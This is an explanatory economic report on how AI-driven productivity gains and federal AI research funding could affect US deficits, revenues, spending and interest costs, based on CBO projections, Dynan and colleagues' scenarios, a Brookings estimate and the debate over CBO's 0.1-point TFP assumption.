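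The effect on the deficit depends on how Congress pays for the research. CBO compared two ways of funding an extra $30 billion a year for ten years:

| | Cuts to noninvestment spending | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Change in real GDP, 2035 | +0.1 percent | +0.1 percent |
| Change in real GDP, 2055 | +0.8 percent | +0.8 percent |
| Change in total deficits, 2026–2035 | –$31 billion | +$303 billion |
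| Change in total deficits, 2026–2055 | –2.1 percent | –1.1 percent |

Borrowing costs more because the government pays interest and competes with businesses for funds. CBO estimates that each dollar borrowed for research reduces private investment by 40 cents. Annual deficits begin to fall only in 2038, after the ten-year period that Congress normally considers.

Scaled down in proportion, CBO's estimates imply that borrowing $1 billion for research would add about $1 billion to deficits over the first decade. It would also raise GDP over 30 years by the equivalent of $7 billion to $11.5 billion today, depending on whether CBO adjusts for the risk that the gains will be smaller than expected. CBO expects cuts in research funding to have roughly the opposite effects, so new AI funding could fail to raise long-run growth if Congress cut other productive research to pay for it.

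These returns depend heavily on how long research stays useful. CBO presented an updated version of the method in May 2026. In *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federal Investment in Research and Development* (2026), Campbell, Nelson and colleagues assume that the value of research to the whole economy declines by 5 percent a year. The standard rate in the research literature is 16 percent, but they argue that it measures how quickly research loses value to its owner. After 15 years, 46 percent of the value would remain at the lower rate and 7 percent at the higher one. They list the rate of decline among the method's main uncertainties.

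The return on AI research may be higher or lower than average. New methods can quickly make old ones obsolete, which would lower it, but AI tools can speed up research in other fields. The averages probably fit computing programs such as NAIRR least well. CBO's update assumes that 54 percent of research funding pays for labor, while a computing program would spend a larger share on hardware that wears out or becomes outdated within a few years.

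## How AI's effect on the economy reaches revenues, outlays and interest costs

CBO expects private businesses' use of generative AI to raise productivity within the ten years of its baseline, whereas federal research takes decades to do so. According to Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, CBO assumes that AI adds 0.1 percentage point a year to the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) in the nonfarm business sector. TFP growth is the part of output growth that more labor or capital does not explain. CBO has not published any AI figure for the years after 2036.

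Nonfarm businesses produce about 75 percent of GDP, so the assumption directly adds about 0.075 point a year to GDP growth, or 0.75 percent to output after ten years. Higher productivity also makes new equipment more profitable, so businesses invest more. Counting such responses, Dynan and colleagues estimate from CBO's earlier work that 0.5 point of extra TFP growth raises GDP by about 5 percent after a decade. The assumed 0.1 point is a fifth as large, so it would raise GDP by about 1 percent. CBO's debt projections imply a GDP of about $46.7 trillion in 2036, and AI would account for roughly $470 billion of that.

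AI is a small part of the growth forecast. CBO expects potential output per worker to grow by 1.6 percent a year through 2030 and 1.4 percent from 2031 to 2036, compared with 1.3 percent from 2008 to 2025. The AI boost is far smaller than the uncertainty in the forecast. In *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), CBO estimates a two-thirds chance that GDP growth, before adjusting for inflation, will average between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year through 2036.

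### Taxes on wages and profits

CBO projects that individual income, payroll and corporate income taxes will equal 16 percent of GDP in 2036. If the government collected the same share of the output that AI adds, revenue would be about $75 billion higher that year. Growth also pushes some people into higher tax brackets, because Congress ties many income thresholds to inflation and leaves others fixed. CBO estimates that this effect would raise revenue by only 0.14 percent of GDP after three decades if total factor productivity growth were 0.5 percentage points higher.

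The gain depends on who earns the extra income. CBO expects wages and salaries to stay near 42 percent of GDP through 2036, while domestic corporate profits fall from 11.1 percent in 2026 to 10.0 percent. Its forecast therefore includes no shift from wages to profits. If profits in 2036 were instead higher by 1 percent of GDP, or $467 billion, and wages were lower by the same amount, profits would be close to their 2026 share.

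| Tax | Rate used | Change in revenue, 2036, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll taxes | 13.6 percent of wages | –63 |
| Individual income taxes on wages | 14.4 percent of wages | –67 |
| Corporate income tax | 12.3 percent of profits | +58 |
| Individual taxes on shareholders' gains | 9 percent of profits after corporate tax | +37 |
| **Net change** | | **About –35** |

The payroll and corporate rates come from dividing CBO's projected receipts by its projected wages and profits. The income tax rate is based on the assumption that two-thirds of individual income tax comes from wages. The 9 percent rate is the one Dynan and colleagues use for capital gains in the top fifth of households. These households can postpone the tax by holding shares or avoid it by leaving the shares to heirs.

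The shift would cost the government nearly half of the $75 billion that AI's extra output brings in. If shareholders paid no tax on their gains, as is true of many foreign and tax-exempt investors, the loss would be about $72 billion. The loss also depends on whose wages fall. A pay cut for high earners reduces payroll taxes less than the same cut for lower earners, because Social Security taxes stop at a maximum wage, but it reduces income taxes more.

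Profits from new AI equipment may be taxed at less than the average corporate rate. CBO estimates that the tax rate on a new equipment investment that only just covers its cost of funding will be around 6 percent. CBO expects business investment to grow by 3.9 percent in 2026 after inflation, partly because of spending on generative AI. In 2024, it warned that early investment of this kind could temporarily reduce taxable income.

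### How benefit programs and agency budgets respond

Faster growth raises federal spending too, but by less than it raises GDP. Dynan and colleagues set out how CBO treats each part of the budget when it tests a faster-growing economy:

| Spending | Effect of faster growth |
|---|---|
| Social Security | New retirees' benefits rise with wages; existing retirees' benefits rise only with prices |
| Medicare | No change for ten years; after that, spending per person rises with GDP per person, plus an allowance for faster growth in health costs |
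| Medicaid and children's health insurance | Similar to Medicare, but fewer people are poor enough to qualify |
| Health insurance marketplace subsidies, food aid, veterans' benefits | No change |
| Discretionary spending | No change |

Some of these assumptions are simplifications. Higher incomes would probably make fewer people eligible for food aid and insurance subsidies, so CBO may slightly overstate that spending. Its treatment of discretionary spending has a larger effect, because agency budgets would keep shrinking relative to the economy, which Dynan and colleagues find implausible. In their own estimates, discretionary spending grows with inflation for ten years and then, after a transition, with GDP. With 0.5 percentage point of extra TFP growth, it would still fall from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent by 2056, compared with 4.0 percent under CBO's method.

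Spending on unemployment benefits depends mainly on layoffs. A laid-off worker generally receives about half of their former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. CBO expects the unemployment rate to fall from 4.6 percent in 2026 to 4.2 percent in 2032, so its baseline includes no lasting rise in unemployment from AI or any other cause.

Health care is where costs are most likely to exceed these estimates. Hospitals have to raise pay when wages rise elsewhere, even if their own staff treat no more patients. A commentator in the Washington Examiner uses a model of growth and health spending to argue that this effect and higher interest rates would cost the government more than faster productivity growth would bring in. That result requires health spending to respond much more strongly than CBO assumes, particularly in the first ten years, when CBO holds Medicare spending unchanged. Dynan and colleagues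 expect some of the same pressure but still find that debt falls relative to GDP.

### Interest rates and the federal debt

The Trump administration and Kevin Warsh, its nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, have cited AI's productivity gains as a reason for lower interest rates. If businesses can produce more with the same workers, prices should rise more slowly, which would give the Fed room to cut rates. Lawder and Cowan, reporting for Reuters on the February baseline, wrote that the small boost that CBO projects from AI undercuts this argument.

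CBO expects faster productivity growth to push interest rates up. This is one of two reasons it gives for rates staying above their average of the past decade; the other is larger federal debt. When new investment earns more, businesses borrow more and compete with the Treasury for savings. Households that expect higher incomes may save less. An AI boom would increase demand for money to build data centers and power plants. But fast growth could attract foreign capital, which would hold rates down.

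CBO projects that the interest rate on 10-year Treasury notes will rise from 4.1 percent in 2026 to an average of 4.4 percent in 2031 through 2036. CBO attributes that increase to investors demanding more compensation for holding long-term bonds, and AI accounts for little of it.

In its growth scenarios, CBO raises interest rates by roughly as much as it raises TFP growth. By that rule, the 0.1 percentage point that AI adds to productivity growth would also raise interest rates by about 0.1 point. That would add $56 billion a year to interest costs on the $56.2 trillion of debt that CBO projects for 2036, once the Treasury had refinanced all of it. This is about three-quarters of the $75 billion in added revenue. The added cost in 2036 would be lower because some older bonds would still pay their original rates.

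CBO regularly measures how sensitive the deficit is to economic changes. The April 2026 edition of its *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* has four cases. As CBO described them in the 2024 edition, they are productivity or the labor force growing 0.1 percentage point more slowly, and interest rates or inflation running 0.1 percentage point higher. Each case adds between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits from 2027 to 2036, or 0.7 to 1.6 percent of the $24.4 trillion CBO projects for those years. Changes in the other direction would reduce deficits by similar amounts.

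A change of 0.1 percentage point in productivity growth moves ten-year deficits by about $300 billion, according to 虎嗅网's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu that summarizes a Washington think tank's research. The tax shares used above give a similar figure of about $370 billion in added revenue from 2027 to 2036, before higher interest rates offset part of it. If AI added nothing to productivity, deficits over the decade would therefore be roughly $300 billion larger than CBO projects.

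In the interest-rate case, the upper limit is about $450 billion in added interest costs over ten years, which assumes that the rate on all federal debt is 0.1 percentage point higher from the start of 2027. CBO's figure must be lower because higher rates apply to existing debt only as it matures, and it can be no more than $379 billion, the top of CBO's range.

### Four scenarios for the next 30 years

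Dynan and colleagues consider much larger effects than CBO does. Their four scenarios come on top of the AI boost already in CBO's projections, in which debt reaches 175 percent of GDP in 2056. They do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

| Scenario | Extra TFP growth, points a year | Reduction in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | Reduction in debt after 30 years, percent of GDP |
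|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39 |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 | None | Top fifth of households | 49 |
| Job losses and new jobs | 0.5 | 2 percent | Top fifth of households | 49 |
| Permanent job losses | 1.0 | 6 percent | Capital owners in the top fifth | 49 |

With shared gains, GDP is 16 percent higher after 30 years and debt reaches 136 percent of GDP, so faster growth offsets about half of the projected rise. Of the 39-point reduction in projected debt, 30 points come from noninterest spending growing more slowly than GDP. Another 7 points come from the combined effect of a larger economy and higher interest rates on existing debt, and only 2 come from revenue. If interest rates did not rise, debt would be lower by another 12 percent of GDP.

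Rising inequality helps the budget because households in the top fifth pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. The government loses some payroll tax, and fewer people leave Medicaid, but the higher tax rate that top households pay outweighs both effects.

In the scenario with job losses and new jobs, about 3 million people at any given time are out of work or have left the labor force because of AI. By comparison, imports from China eliminated 1.5 million to 2 million U.S. manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. Debt still falls by 49 points because Dynan and colleagues assume that the remaining workers make up the lost output, and it would fall by less if output dropped. They also leave out the cost of benefits for people without jobs.

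With permanent job losses, GDP is 35 percent higher after 30 years, yet debt falls no further than in the two scenarios with half as much extra productivity growth. All the extra income goes to owners of capital, and Dynan and colleagues assume it is taxed at only 15 percent. They average a 10 percent rate on ordinary returns to new investment with a 28 percent rate on existing assets and unusually high profits, then lower the result to allow for tax evasion. If the income were taxed at the 25.9 percent rate instead, debt would fall by 94 percentage points, to 81 percent of GDP, well below its level today. With gains this large, the tax treatment of AI income affects the debt about as much as the amount of growth does.

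### Whether Congress would let spending lag

Dynan and colleagues doubt that the improvement would last, because most of it requires Congress to accept a government that shrinks relative to the economy. Retirees would fall behind workers, and spending on roads, schools and defense would fall behind private spending. Historically, Congress has not let that happen. Over six decades, revenue, nondefense discretionary spending, and spending on benefit programs outside Social Security and health care have shown no trend relative to GDP. Defense spending has shown none for three decades.

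If noninterest spending kept pace with GDP, only about 9 of the 39 points would remain in the scenario with shared gains. Tax cuts could remove the 2 points that come from revenue. Elmendorf told The Center Square that faster growth improves the budget in these estimates only if the government does nothing about the disruption, and that he neither expects nor recommends inaction.

The cost of a response would depend heavily on its form. Elmendorf favors training and job placement. He would revive Trade Adjustment Assistance, a lapsed program for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, and open it to people who lose jobs for any reason. Congress gave the program $633.6 million in fiscal year 2021, when it served 107,454 workers, or about $5,900 each. At that rate, helping 3 million people a year would cost about $18 billion. A universal payment of $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion,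 nearly as much as the government now spends on everything except defense and interest.

### A ten-year estimate from Brookings

The Brookings Institution, a think tank, published a more optimistic estimate that month. In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) model a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity and find that it could reduce the annual deficit by about 5 percent of GDP by 2036, to roughly 2 percent. *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt* (Bove, 2026) reports the result in dollars, but the $2.2 trillion appears to be the reduction in one year's deficit, since 5 percent of CBO's projected GDP for 2036 is about $2.3 trillion. The reduction in debt over the decade would be larger.

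Harris and colleagues then add five effects that could take back more than half of the gain:

- People live longer and collect retirement benefits for more years.
- Displaced workers turn to income support.
- Income moves from wages to capital, which faces lower tax rates.
- Interest rates rise.
- An international AI arms race pushes up defense spending.

With those offsets, the deficit in 2036 would probably stay above 4 percent of GDP. Dynan and colleagues' estimates include the higher interest rates, and their scenario with permanent job losses also includes the shift to capital, but none of their estimates include longer lives or an arms race. The Brookings estimate is larger mainly because it assumes a much bigger rise in productivity. Harris and colleagues find that GDP growth affects the deficit far more than any other variable.

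Riedl (2026), in *Even an AI-sparked economic miracle will not save the federal budget*, argues that AI is unlikely to save the trillions of dollars a year that Congress would need to avoid hard choices. The Brookings estimate reaches that scale only before the offsets. Ma estimates that steadying the debt would require growth of 5 to 6 percent a year, compared with the 3 percent that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has in mind. Even the scenario with permanent job losses adds only about 1 percentage point to annual GDP growth.

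### The dispute over CBO's assumption

Elmendorf would put a bigger AI boost than 0.1 point in a forecast today, though he told The Center Square that nobody can know the right number. The economist Dean Baker argues in *The Democrats Are Back and the Deficit Hawks Are Singing* (2026) that the enormous spending on data centers makes sense only if productivity surges, and that CBO's projection of 1.5 percent annual productivity growth leaves out such a surge. His example is a rise to 2.5 percent. But the spending shows only what investors expect, and they could be wrong about the size or timing of the gains.

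Labor productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4 percent a year since 2022. The faster growth would support a larger boost from AI if AI had caused it, but *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concludes that the data are too thin to credit AI.

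Huxiu describes three tests in the CSIS research. A breakdown of growth by source shows that slower growth in labor explains all of the acceleration in productivity. Growth in capital also slowed, although widespread use of AI should have required more capital. A comparison of industries links the productivity gains to labor hoarding, in which companies kept more workers than they needed during the pandemic and later operated with fewer. Six measures of industries' exposure to AI do not explain any significant part of the gains.

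The remaining test uses figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which adjusts TFP for how intensively companies use their workers and machines. Adjusted TFP grew by 0.07 percent in the four quarters through March 2026, while labor productivity grew by 2.5 percent. This is the most direct evidence against an AI boom in the data so far, because CBO's assumption also concerns TFP. But a single year of adjusted TFP is noisy, and companies may need time to reorganize work around a new technology before output rises.

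According to Huxiu, the government might have to borrow up to $2.2 trillion more if the gains from labor hoarding run out. If each 0.1-point shortfall in annual productivity growth adds $300 billion to borrowing, growth would have to fall short by about 0.7 point, seven times the boost CBO attributes to AI. CBO's projection of 1.5 percent is also far below the 2.4 percent growth of recent years, so the agency already expects most of the acceleration to fade.

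The CSIS evidence is a good reason not to treat the productivity growth since 2022 as proof that AI is working. It is much weaker evidence about the next ten years, the period Elmendorf's case for a larger boost concerns. AI systems have improved a lot since CBO completed its forecast in December 2025, so its 0.1-point boost now looks more likely to be too low than too high. The administration's forecast of 3.0 percent annual growth, which AEI compares with CBO's 1.8 percent, would require a far larger change than the evidence yet supports.
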